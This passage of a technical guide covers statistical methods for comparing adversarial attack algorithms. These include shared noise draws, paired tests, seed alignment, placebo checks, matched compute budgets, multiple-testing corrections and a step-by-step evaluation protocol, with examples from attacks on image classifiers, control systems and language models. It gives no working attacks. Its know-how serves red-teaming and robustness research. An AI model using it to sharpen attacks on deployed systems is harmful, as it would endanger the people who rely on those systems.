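The best-known guarantee that $\rho$ is at least zero requires both costs to move in the same direction as each noise value increases. It holds because increasing functions of independent random variables can't be negatively correlated. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, describe an earlier theorem by Heidelberger and Iglehart for systems in which a higher current state always makes a higher next state more likely. They add a guarantee for systems, such as a first-come-first-served queue, in which no event cancels another already under way and changing the order of events does not change what can happen next. They advise checking what happens when events change order.

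An attack that fails whenever $u+w$ is below a threshold satisfies the first condition, because a larger $w$ can only help it, whatever the action. The quadratic cost in the one-step example does not satisfy it, because that cost falls as the output approaches the target and rises again beyond it. The correlation between the actions 0.909 and 0.6 is still high, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

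Glasserman and Yao also emphasise continuity. If small changes to a system cause only small changes in its output on each draw, the variance of a paired difference falls to zero as the two systems become alike. Continuity can fail for two nearly identical attacks if a tiny change in the action sometimes triggers an alarm or a different response.

*Cord* (2026) proves a different guarantee for attacks produced by the same random algorithm, such as two restarts. If two alternatives are drawn independently from one distribution, sharing the remaining randomness cannot increase the variance of their difference. This holds on average over possible pairs, so sharing can still increase the variance for a particular pair, as it does for the actions 0.5 and 1.5.

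Shared random numbers can also do harm in realistic models. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, a 1979 simulation study, reports a typical inventory model in which they made the results of different policies negatively correlated, increasing the variance of the estimated difference between them. Another early study, *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation*, considers adding *antithetic variates*, a technique that runs each system on a draw and on its mirror image. Combining the two techniques can create unwanted negative correlations, and no design is always best, so the study recommends choosing the design after a few pilot runs. This approach would also suit a comparison of attacks.

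### What Chen and Zhu's p-values imply

Chen and Zhu used paired t-tests in both of their 50-draw experiments. They report p-values but no t statistics or correlations. Readers can calculate the missing values from the p-values and the separate standard errors if they assume two-sided tests with 49 degrees of freedom.

| | Linear system | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy cost minus planned cost | 1,480.5 | 0.20 × 10⁻⁴ |
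| Reported p-value | 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| Paired t implied by the p-value | 114 | 137 |
| Unpaired t from the separate standard errors | 114 | 7.6 |
| Implied correlation | not recoverable | 0.998 |

In the linear experiment, pairing had almost no effect because the optimal policy's cost hardly varied, so shared draws could cancel little of the noise in the greedy attack's cost. The standard error of the mean cost was 12.99 for the greedy attack and 0.02 for the optimal policy, so the standard error of the difference had to lie between 12.97 and 13.01, whatever the correlation.

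Pairing greatly reduced the standard error of the difference between the two attacks in the output-growth experiment. The attacks had standard errors of 0.018 and 0.019, so separate draws would give a standard error of 0.026 for the difference, whereas the paired t of 137 implies one of about 0.0015 (all in units of $10^{-4}$). The correlation between the two attacks' results is therefore about 0.998, or at least 0.996 after allowing for rounding in the published figures. Matching the precision of the 50 shared draws would have taken about 16,000 separate draws per attack.

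Chen and Zhu do not name the two methods compared in the output-growth test, but the p-value must refer to the planner and the greedy attack. The cost of no attack had a much larger standard error, 0.140, so comparing it with the cost of either attack could not have produced a t above about 32.

The output-growth model had the smaller p-value, although its effect was also smaller. Greedy costs were only 7 per cent above the planner's in that model, but about 130 times the optimal policy's in the linear system. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the two means were equal. It becomes smaller when the difference is larger, but also when the noise is smaller or there are more draws. The difference itself and its confidence interval show the size of the effect.

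Such extreme p-values also depend on the differences being normally distributed far into the tails, and 50 observations are too few to confirm that. A *sign-flip test* assumes only that, if the attacks were equally good, a difference of any given size would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test compares the observed mean with the means from all $2^n$ ways of assigning signs to the $n$ differences, so its two-sided p-value cannot be below $2/2^n$. For 50 pairs, that limit is about $2\times10^{-15}$, and a p-value that small would be just as convincing.

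With few pairs, a paired test may be unable to produce a significant result. *CÆNL* (2026), which evaluates a training method for neural networks, used six paired seeds in its main tests. The smallest possible p-value was then 2/64, or 0.031, and correcting for multiple comparisons raised it above 0.05, so no result could have been significant, however large the effect. A later part of the study used ten seeds, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.002.

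Both tests also assume that the pairs are independent of one another. This assumption fails if an evaluator changes the seed but reuses much of the same data. *Beyond Differences* (2026) uses a correction that replaces the variance of the mean difference, $s_d^2/J$ for $J$ seeds, by

$$s_d^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{r}{1-r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the differences from different seeds. With 50 seeds and a correlation of only 0.05, the corrected variance is 3.6 times as large. More seeds cannot reduce the second term, so an evaluator who wants a more precise answer needs new data.

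### Paired seeds in an economic simulator

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested paired seeds in a system where the seed affects a long learning process. The simulator contains 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. Sharma compared economies with and without a universal basic income, training both versions on each of 22 seeds. The statistical problem is the same as in evaluating attacks, though the study did not involve any.

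The government's objective was to raise output per person, reduce inequality, or do both. The correlation between the two versions depended on the objective and the outcome.

| Government's objective | Correlation for output | Correlation for wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.917 | 0.681 |
| Output and equality | 0.993 | 0.963 |
| Equality | 0.951 | 0.910 |

Under the combined objective, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95 per cent interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it. Only the paired interval excludes zero. Sharma calculated both intervals from the same 44 runs, so the wider one estimates what separate seeds would have given. Actually running separate seeds would also have changed the central estimate.

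To express the gain in computing time, Sharma defines an *effective sample size*, the number of separately seeded runs that would be as precise as $r$ paired runs:

$$r_{\text{eff}}=\frac{r}{1-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}\approx\frac{r}{1-\rho}.$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two versions' results, and the approximation holds when they are similar. The approximation gives a factor of 3 for a correlation of 0.681 and 27 for 0.963. The two published intervals for wealth inequality imply a factor of about 21, or roughly 930 separate runs instead of 44. The difference between 27 and 21 is probably due to unequal standard deviations, the tests' different degrees of freedom and rounding.

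Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes and the seed largely determines which one. Adding basic income then causes only small changes within that regime. Under the combined objective, adding basic income typically changed output by about 6 per cent of the variation between seeds. An attack strong enough to push a learning system into a different regime would probably weaken the correlation.

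Sharma's data do not support the paper's claim that paired evaluation found lower income inequality under the equality objective. The paper's table gives a change of +0.002, with a paired interval from −0.021 to 0.026. Sharma also measures how often estimates from smaller samples have the same sign as the full estimate, but those samples come from the same 22 seeds, so the test partly compares the data with themselves. The study covers one simulator and one policy change, and Sharma notes that the gain from pairing may be smaller if much of the randomness is outside the seed's control.

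### Successes, failures and language models

Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 per cent of draws and attack B on 50 per cent. If the noise is shared and B never succeeds where A fails, A alone succeeds on 10 per cent of draws and B alone on none. With separate noise, these figures are 30 and 20 per cent. The average difference is 10 points in both cases, but its variance per pair is 0.09 with sharing and 0.49 without, so separate draws require more than five times as many pairs for the same precision. *McNemar's test*, the usual paired test for such results, uses only the draws on which exactly one attack succeeds, because the others give no evidence about which attack is better.

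Pairing also helps when two attacks share test items rather than random noise. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (2026) compares attacks on classifiers of recordings from event cameras. On one data set, the success rates were 81.6 per cent (interval 77.2 to 85.6) and 84.5 per cent (80.3 to 88.5). These intervals overlap heavily, yet the paired difference was 2.9 points (0.9 to 5.1), so overlapping intervals are poor evidence that two attacks are equally good. Pairing removes the variation that arises because some clips are easy for both attacks and others are hard for both.

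In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) sample from different language models using the same random noise. Their sampler adds a random number to each possible token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models that use the same random numbers and assign the same probabilities therefore choose the same token. In a comparison of two small Llama models on computer-science questions, sharing the noise reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by 40 per cent. The reduction reached 75 per cent for very similar models and was practically zero for very different ones.

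These experiments gave different models the same prompt, but two attacks on one model send it different prompts, so its probabilities may differ from the first token onwards and the correlation could be weak. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which an evaluator outside the company may not have.

Sharing noise draws does not change the average difference between two attacks, but it can change how often one beats the other. In the one-step example, the action 0.6 has a lower cost than the best action on 37 per cent of shared draws but in about half of comparisons on separate draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this change in win rates can reverse a ranking of three models. In their experiment with an automatic judge, a Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first with separate noise, but the uncompressed model alone came first with shared noise. An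 evaluator who reports how often one attack beats another should therefore state whether both attacks used the same draws.

### The same seed can give different noise

Setting the same seed for two attacks guarantees only that the generator produces the same sequence of numbers. The two runs may still use the same number for different purposes, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. In their example, a program decides whether each person in turn catches a disease. If person 1 is infected, the program draws an extra random number to set the incubation time. A vaccine that protects person 1 removes this extra draw, so the program uses the second number in the sequence for person 2 instead of the third. This can change whether person 2 is infected, even though nothing connects the two people.

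An attack that makes its own random draws has the same effect if it shares the victim's generator. If it takes one number before the victim's first noise value, all of the victim's noise values shift by one place. The planner in Zhang and colleagues' study samples an imagined future at each step, so it would shift the victim's data stream in this way if both used one generator.

Misalignment does not bias the estimate of either attack's expected cost, and a paired test across independent seeds remains valid. But the evaluator loses most of the gain in precision, and the difference on a single seed no longer isolates the attack's effect. Buffalo and colleagues add that the correlation can become negative by accident.

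Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, compared runs that only shared a seed with runs that matched every random decision. They simulated a treatment to prevent deaths from bleeding after childbirth. When 10 per cent of women received the treatment, matching reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision by a factor of 38. At 90 per cent coverage the factor was 3, because the treatment changed much more of what happened.

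The gain also fell over time in a model of HIV, where the effects of a prevention programme gradually spread through the population. For infections prevented, the gain was a factor of 24 after five years, 2.3 after 20 and 1.4 after 50. Matched noise will probably help most when comparing attacks whose effects are small or short-lived.

### Naming each draw and checking the code

Buffalo and colleagues' remedy is to tie each random number to a named event instead of its place in a sequence. For an event $e$ and a seed $s$, the program calculates

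$$U_e=g(s,\text{name of }e),$$

where $g$ is a fixed function whose outputs look random. The name might be "environment noise, day 3" or "victim's response, prompt 12, try 4". An attack can then add or skip other draws without affecting this one. Suitable generators already exist. Buffalo and colleagues cite tests in which one was about half as fast as a common conventional generator and another slightly faster.

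The names have to distinguish all events that should be independent. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no correlation between different questions when each answer from a language model had its own seed. When all questions in one pass shared a seed, the same random numbers could favour the same answer letter throughout the test, and groups of questions tended to be right or wrong together. If such sharing gave the results for 100 prompts a correlation of 0.025, the variance of their average success rate would be 3.5 times as large as with independent results. An evaluator should therefore share noise between attacks for the same prompt and try number, but not between prompts.

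The attacker's own random choices need separate names as well. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, uses separate names to distinguish a player's random choices from the game's chance events. In an attack evaluation, this also prevents the more serious error of accidentally letting the attacker foresee the noise. If the attacker samples possible noise from a generator with the victim's seed, its samples may include the exact noise the victim is about to receive, and its cost then looks too low.

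A *placebo check* can reveal faulty matching. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a vaccine that has no effect but still makes the program carry out its additional random draws. Every outcome should be identical to that of a run without the vaccine. For attack code, the evaluator runs the complete algorithm, including its random search, but replaces every action with zero just before it reaches the victim. The realised cost should then exactly equal the cost of no attack on every seed, not just on average, apart from any known rounding differences in the hardware.

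*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) compares rules that decide how many responses to sample from a language model. Each trial puts the available responses in one random order, and every rule takes its responses from the start of that order. When the new rule's weight on waiting time is zero, its results match the older rule's exactly. An evaluator could use the same method to compare attacks with different numbers of tries.

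Passing the placebo check does not prove that the noise will match during a real attack. If a program for Lakshminarayana and colleagues' system draws the controller's random error only after an alarm, it passes the check because a zero attack sets off no extra alarms. A real attack would still shift the later noise. A stricter check would record the noise value of every named event in a real attack and in a run without one, then confirm that events occurring in both have the same value.

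### Deciding which noise is the same

The evaluator has to specify which events in two runs count as the same. In Chen and Zhu's model of output growth, for example, two attacks may put the economy under different equations in the same quarter. The evaluator must then either rescale one shared standard normal number for both equations or keep a separate noise series for each.

Glasserman and Yao's analysis supports rescaling the same random number for each equation to reduce variance, since this makes the two noise values as strongly correlated as their distributions allow. The noise in the first two equations has standard deviations of 0.0062 and 0.0132. The difference between the two noise values has a variance of 0.000049 with a rescaled number and 0.000213 with separate series. The correlation of 0.998 between the two attacks' costs suggests that Chen and Zhu's program either shared noise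 across the equations or rarely had the two attacks under different equations.

The choice also determines what a difference on a single draw means. With rescaling, both economies have the same good or bad luck in a quarter, but it affects one more strongly. With separate series, changing the equation also changes the luck. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar choice for a patient who meets a different health worker in each run, where the chance of infection can be tied to the appointment or to the particular pair of people.

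An evaluator of attacks on a language model could set the sampling noise by each prompt's number in the test set or by its exact wording. Two attacks that reword the same request differently share noise only if the number determines it. If the wording determines it, comparing the attacks is no more precise than it would be with separate draws.

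## Designing a comparison of attack algorithms

Sharing noise draws makes a comparison more precise, but the evaluator first has to decide what to compare. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to settle the purpose of a test first, because every later choice depends on it. The guidance covers automated tests of language models and excludes adversarial testing, but the same order of decisions works for attacks.

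### Choosing the quantity

Suppose attack A always has a cost of 10, while attack B has a cost of 5 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise.

| Quantity | Attack A | Attack B | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8.5 | B |
| Median | 10 | 5 | B |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 40 | A |
| Average of the worst tenth | 10 | 40 | A |

The mean suits an attacker who attacks many times and cares about total cost. The median describes a typical run, but B's median would still be 5 even if its rare failures cost 4,000. A high quantile can account for the failures, but the result may depend on which quantile the evaluator picks; for example, B's 89th percentile is 5 and its 91st is 40.

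The average of the worst tenth of costs avoids this jump. Its general form, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_z\left\{z+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(C-z,\,0)]}{1-\alpha}\right\},$$

where $C$ is the realised cost and $\alpha=0.9$ for the worst tenth. The $\alpha$ quantile is a minimising value of $z$, and the second term adds the average excess above it. For attack B, setting $z=5$ leaves an excess of 35 with probability 0.1, which gives $5+3.5/0.1=40$.

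To estimate this quantity from $n$ draws, the evaluator averages the $n/10$ highest costs. In small samples, this estimate is too low on average. With ten draws, it is the single highest cost. Because 35 per cent of such samples contain no failure of attack B, the estimate averages 27.8 instead of 40. With 100 draws, it still averages about 36.

Rare failures also distort the mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to experiments on systems that learn by trial and error, describes an algorithm that did very badly in about 5 per cent of runs. Ten runs have a 60 per cent chance of including none of these failures, and the algorithm then looks better and more consistent than it is. Some researchers drop the best and worst quarters of runs and average the rest. For attack B that average is 5, because it excludes the failures. According to the guide, this method is most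 useful for averaging over many tasks, some of them trivial or nearly impossible, and should not be used to hide an algorithm's failures.

For a single use of an attack, the guide recommends a *tolerance interval*, a range that contains a stated share of individual runs with a stated confidence. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, its width does not shrink to zero as the number of runs grows. A one-sided version needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With 29 independent draws, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that at least 90 per cent of future costs will not exceed the highest cost observed.

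All these costs are the attacker's, so the "worst tenth" contains the runs that went badly for the attacker. A defender who fears one very damaging attack should look at the opposite tail, and attack B is more dangerous on nine draws in ten. The defender also doesn't care how much effort the attacker spent. An evaluator should therefore record damage and effort separately, even if the main result combines them.

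### Matching knowledge and computation

Unless the study is about the value of information, every attack should have the same knowledge of the noise, make the same observations during a run and be allowed the same number of attempts on the victim. Running no-attack and clairvoyant baselines on the same noise draws shows how much room for improvement there was. Matching the computation used to prepare attacks is harder because they use it in different ways.

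Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, measure the strength of an attack on a randomised image classifier by its total number of gradient computations:

$$\text{strength}=k\times m,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps and $m$ the number of EOT samples per step. One step with 100 samples and 100 steps with one sample each both need 100 gradients, although counting steps alone would make the second attack look 100 times as strong.

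Counting gradients changes what an experiment shows about EOT. On a classifier that first rotates each picture by a random angle, an attack with 10 steps and five samples per step succeeded on every picture, but so did one with 50 steps and one sample per step, which uses the same 50 gradients. Gao and colleagues also repeated published attacks on five other defences without averaging over samples. These attacks still succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of pictures, in one case with 200 gradients instead of 30,000. A series of small steps already averages over some of the noise, so EOT adds little when the noise is weak.

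With stronger noise, EOT helped even at equal computation. Against randomised smoothing, the success rate was 40.3 per cent for 100 steps with ten samples each and 34.8 per cent for 1,000 steps with one sample each. With 1,000 pictures, this gap is about 2.5 standard errors, ignoring the gain in precision from testing both attacks on the same pictures. If the evaluators had given both attacks 100 steps, EOT would have used ten times as much computation, and they could not have separated its benefit from that of the extra gradients.

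Gao and colleagues explain in their appendix that attacks with the same gradient count can take different amounts of time. If a processor has enough memory to compute all $m$ samples at once, 100 steps with ten samples take about as long as 100 steps with one, while 1,000 steps with one sample take about ten times as long. The count also weights all gradients equally, although a gradient through a coarse surrogate of a purifier takes much less computation than one through the full purifier. Gao and colleagues did not look for the best division between steps and samples, so a comparison should let the division be chosen separately for each attack within the total.

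*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts every forward pass (computing the classifier's answer) and every backward pass (computing a gradient), and stops an attack at 2,000 passes in all. This total includes restarts and internal searches, which a count of steps would miss. Running time can still rank attacks differently. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attack APGD used 755 backward passes per picture and took 892 seconds, while another, PDPGD, used 995 and took 280 seconds. Part of the difference came from how programmers had written the code.

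The right limit depends on what the attacker lacks. If the attacker has little access to the victim, the evaluator should allow every attack the same number of submissions. A limit on running time is better when the attacker has limited hardware, provided every attack runs on the same machine. A limit on passes is easier for other researchers to reproduce and suits a comparison of the algorithms themselves. An evaluator can match one of these quantities across attacks and report the others.

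Tuning uses computation too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the same number of settings for each algorithm. If one attack has one adjustable number and another has two, the evaluator might try six values for the first attack and six combinations for the second, using three values of one number and two of the other. The guide also shows how a new algorithm can look much better than it is when it is compared with a standard algorithm whose settings were chosen for a different task.

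A score on fresh noise then describes the chosen settings, not the best the algorithm could do. To make a claim about the algorithm together with its tuning, an evaluator has to repeat the tuning as well. The guide suggests approximating this with less computation by resampling the tuning runs many times and selecting the best setting each time.

### Comparing over a range of perturbation sizes

Attacks with equal knowledge and computation may still rank differently at different limits on perturbation size. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, plotted success against perturbation size for two well-known attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the curves crossed. Two studies that each tested only one size, one below the crossing and one above it, would rank these attacks in opposite orders even if neither study made an error.

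One recommended method is to test each attack across a stated range and compare the areas under the curves. The choice of range still affects the comparison, as in this invented example.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at size 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Success at size 4 | 50% | 30% |
| Success at size 8 | 70% | 95% |
| Average over sizes 0 to 8 | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Average over sizes 4 to 8 | 60.0% | 62.5% |

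The averages come from joining the points with straight lines. Attack A has the better average over the full range, but attack B does over the upper half, so the evaluator should choose the range before seeing the results, based on what a real attacker could do, and publish the whole curve. Wu and colleagues also offer fitted polynomial curves, but some of these went above 100 per cent or below zero, which straight lines between the points cannot do.

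A cost that includes a weighted penalty on effort has the same problem. In the one-step example, the action 0.909 has a lower expected cost than 0.6 when the weight is 0.1, but a higher one when the weight exceeds about 0.33. Repeating the comparison at several weights shows whether the ranking depends on the weight.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, point out that areas are not comparable between classifiers with different accuracy before the attack. *AttackBench* corrects for this with a score it calls optimality:

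$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho_*(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack and $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy under attack $a$ at size $\varepsilon$. The curve $\rho_*$ combines all the tested attacks by taking, for each picture, the smallest change with which any of them succeeded. It reaches zero at size $\varepsilon_0$. An attack that matches the combination on every picture scores 100 per cent.

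Programs that should have been equivalent scored very differently. APGD scored 90.9 per cent in its original code and about 26 per cent in another library, which restarted the attack five times by default and so used up its passes too early. On a different data set, the original code scored 39.1 per cent and a library version with a different loss function scored 97 per cent. An evaluator should check that the code for each algorithm can reproduce its published results before claiming that one is better than another.

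When the victim model is randomised, the smallest successful perturbation among a hundred attacks may have succeeded only because of a lucky noise draw. The evaluator can avoid this by running each attack to completion at each perturbation size, scoring the result on fresh noise, and plotting those scores against size.

### Setting the number of draws

The evaluator can now decide the smallest difference in cost that would matter, $\Delta$, and run a small pilot to estimate $s_d$, the standard deviation of the paired differences between two attacks. A test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, so the number of independent pairs needed is

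$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8\,s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this kind of planning to language models. In one of Miller's examples, reproduced in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes about 969 questions when the variance of the paired differences is 1/9.

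Without pairing, and with equal spread $\sigma$ in both groups, the number needed per group is $2(2.8\sigma/\Delta)^2$. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this formula to a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs. Detecting a gap of 5 points then takes 16 runs per method, a gap of 3 takes 44, and a gap of 2 takes 99. The guide warns against using the spread between prompts within one run as $\sigma$, because the number of runs needed depends on the spread between runs.

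The pilot's estimate of $s_d$ is uncertain. If the differences are normal, the evaluator could need anywhere from half to more than three times the $n$ planned from a pilot of ten draws. With 30 draws, the range is 0.6 to 1.8 times the planned $n$. It is safer to plan with a value of $s_d$ towards the upper end of its confidence interval. The evaluator should also fix $n$ before the main experiment, because testing after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false positive from 5 to about 14 per cent.

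Comparing algorithms on very few draws can suggest a difference that doesn't exist. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms on five seeds each and obtained a p-value of 0.031. A *bootstrap* interval for the difference in performance, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results with replacement, also excluded zero, even though the two algorithms performed equally well.

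Advice on the minimum number of runs varies. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) found that bootstrap intervals were often wrong with few seeds, and it recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and task. In the example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* with 5 per cent failures, about 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval. The number needed depends on how skewed the costs are, so no single minimum suits every comparison.

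### Separating victims, inputs and noise

More noise draws do not reveal how an attack would do on new inputs or new victims. Suppose an evaluator tests $N$ inputs on one victim, with $R$ independent draws for each. The average success rate then has variance

$$\frac1N\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the success probability $p$ between inputs, and $\mu_w$, the average of $p(1-p)$, is the variance due to noise. Raising $R$ reduces only the second term.

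Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both terms by running 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the same 99 problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14 per cent for the median model, because most problems gave the same result on all five runs.

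Repetition can be worth more for attacks. In the earlier set of prompts whose success probabilities varied widely, with an average of 0.2, $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.071 and $\mu_w$ is 0.089. Unlimited repetition would then narrow the interval by a third. Zhou and colleagues also derive the number of repeats that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}},$$

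where $c_p$ is the cost of adding an input and $c_g$ the cost of one run. If a new prompt costs as much as 20 responses, the best number for these prompts is five. A pilot with two or three runs per input is enough for a rough estimate of both variances. To compare two attacks, the evaluator should estimate them from the paired differences, and a study of K-try success needs at least $K$ runs whatever this formula gives.

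The right interval depends on the claim. In *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second.

For a claim about similar inputs, the evaluator can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole inputs with replacement, keeps all the draws and all the attacks' results for each one, and recalculates the difference between the attacks. The evaluator repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) applies this method to 15 tasks with five attempts each, and reports that intervals based on separate attempts are typically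 about 1.5 times narrower.

Some researchers also resample the draws within each chosen input. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this *hierarchical bootstrap* as more conservative. Each input's average already contains noise from its draws, and resampling the draws adds more.

For a claim about a fixed set of inputs, the evaluator resamples only the draws within each input. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) does this for 56 video games with three runs each, using 50,000 resamples. With only three runs per game, the basic method understates the standard error by about 18 per cent, however many resamples the evaluator draws.

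Victims are usually the scarcest unit. *AttackBench* has nine, which is many for a study of attacks. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this problem for rankings of language models, reports that tests with only 11 to 20 independent groups can have false-positive rates of 8 to 12 per cent instead of 5, and that a common rule is to use about 50 groups. An evaluator with only a few victims should report the results for each one separately and limit the claim to those victims.

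Two further kinds of dependence are easy to miss. If one noise draw affects every input at once, the evaluator has to resample whole draws, such as whole days when one day's weather affects all the forecasts for that day. If the attack algorithm is random, the evaluator has to run several independent searches to support a claim about it, and resample whole searches.

### Testing several attacks

Comparing six attacks in pairs takes 15 tests. If the tests were independent and all six attacks equally good, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 54 per cent. Colas and colleagues recommend the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and detects at least as many real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first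 p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the differences reported as significant.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either of the last two methods to all pairs, including those the user might not have reported. With the Bonferroni threshold for 15 pairs, the evaluator needs about 80 per cent more draws than for a single test to keep the same chance of detecting a given difference. Comparing one new attack with five existing ones takes only five tests, which require about 50 per cent more draws than a single test. Testing at several perturbation sizes or on several victims increases the number of tests, so it helps to choose one main comparison in advance.

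### From the question to the claim

The table assumes that the attacks have matching budgets and that the evaluator states the victims, the inputs and the noise distribution.

| Question | Quantity | Noise used for scoring | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage | Mean realised cost, or mean damage if effort is irrelevant | Fresh draws, shared by all attacks | One attack has a lower expected cost than another under these conditions |
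| One-off damage | Chance of reaching a stated level of damage, a quantile, or the average of the relevant tail | Many fresh draws, with one try on each | A single use of the attack reaches this level with this probability |
| Damage with retries | K-try success, or the lowest cost in $K$ tries | At least $K$ fresh draws per input, with the same dependence between tries as in real use | An attacker with $K$ tries succeeds on this share of inputs |
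| Worst case with known noise | Mean cost of the best clairvoyant attack found | The draws that the attacker knew in advance | An attacker who knows the noise can do at least this well |

The protocol below puts the decisions in order for a comparison on fresh noise.

```
write down the question, quantity, victims, inputs, budgets and main comparison
tune every attack within the same budget, then fix its settings
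run a pilot on separate noise and set the numbers of inputs and draws
write down the analysis and the correction for multiple tests

for each victim v and input i:
    for each attack a, including "no attack":
        plan[a] = prepare(a, v, i, budget)     # never sees the scoring noise
    for each draw r:
        w = fresh_noise(v, i, r)               # the same w for every attack
        for each attack a:
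            save damage, effort and cost of run(plan[a], v, i, w)

run the placebo check on every attack
for each planned pair of attacks (a, b):
    difference = quantity(costs of a) - quantity(costs of b)
    interval = repeat the calculation on resampled inputs,
               or on resampled draws if the claim covers only these inputs
correct for all planned tests
report every planned comparison, including those with no clear difference
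```

For an attack policy, `plan` is the rule itself, which receives observations during the run but never `w` directly.

The most useful data to publish are the costs on individual draws. Readers can use them to calculate a different quantity, pair the results or check for rare failures. With such data, nobody would have to work out the correlation in Chen and Zhu's experiment from a p-value. A complete release would contain:

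- the cost, damage and effort for every attack on every draw, including failed and interrupted runs, with labels for the victim, input, draw and search;
- the seeds, the rule that assigns random numbers to events, and the code and software versions;
- the passes, submissions and running time that each attack used, including tuning, and every setting tried;
- the pilot results, the planned number of draws and each later change to the protocol, with the reason for it and its effect on the results;
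- for language models, the judge's label for every response and the human checks of those labels, without the text of harmful responses.
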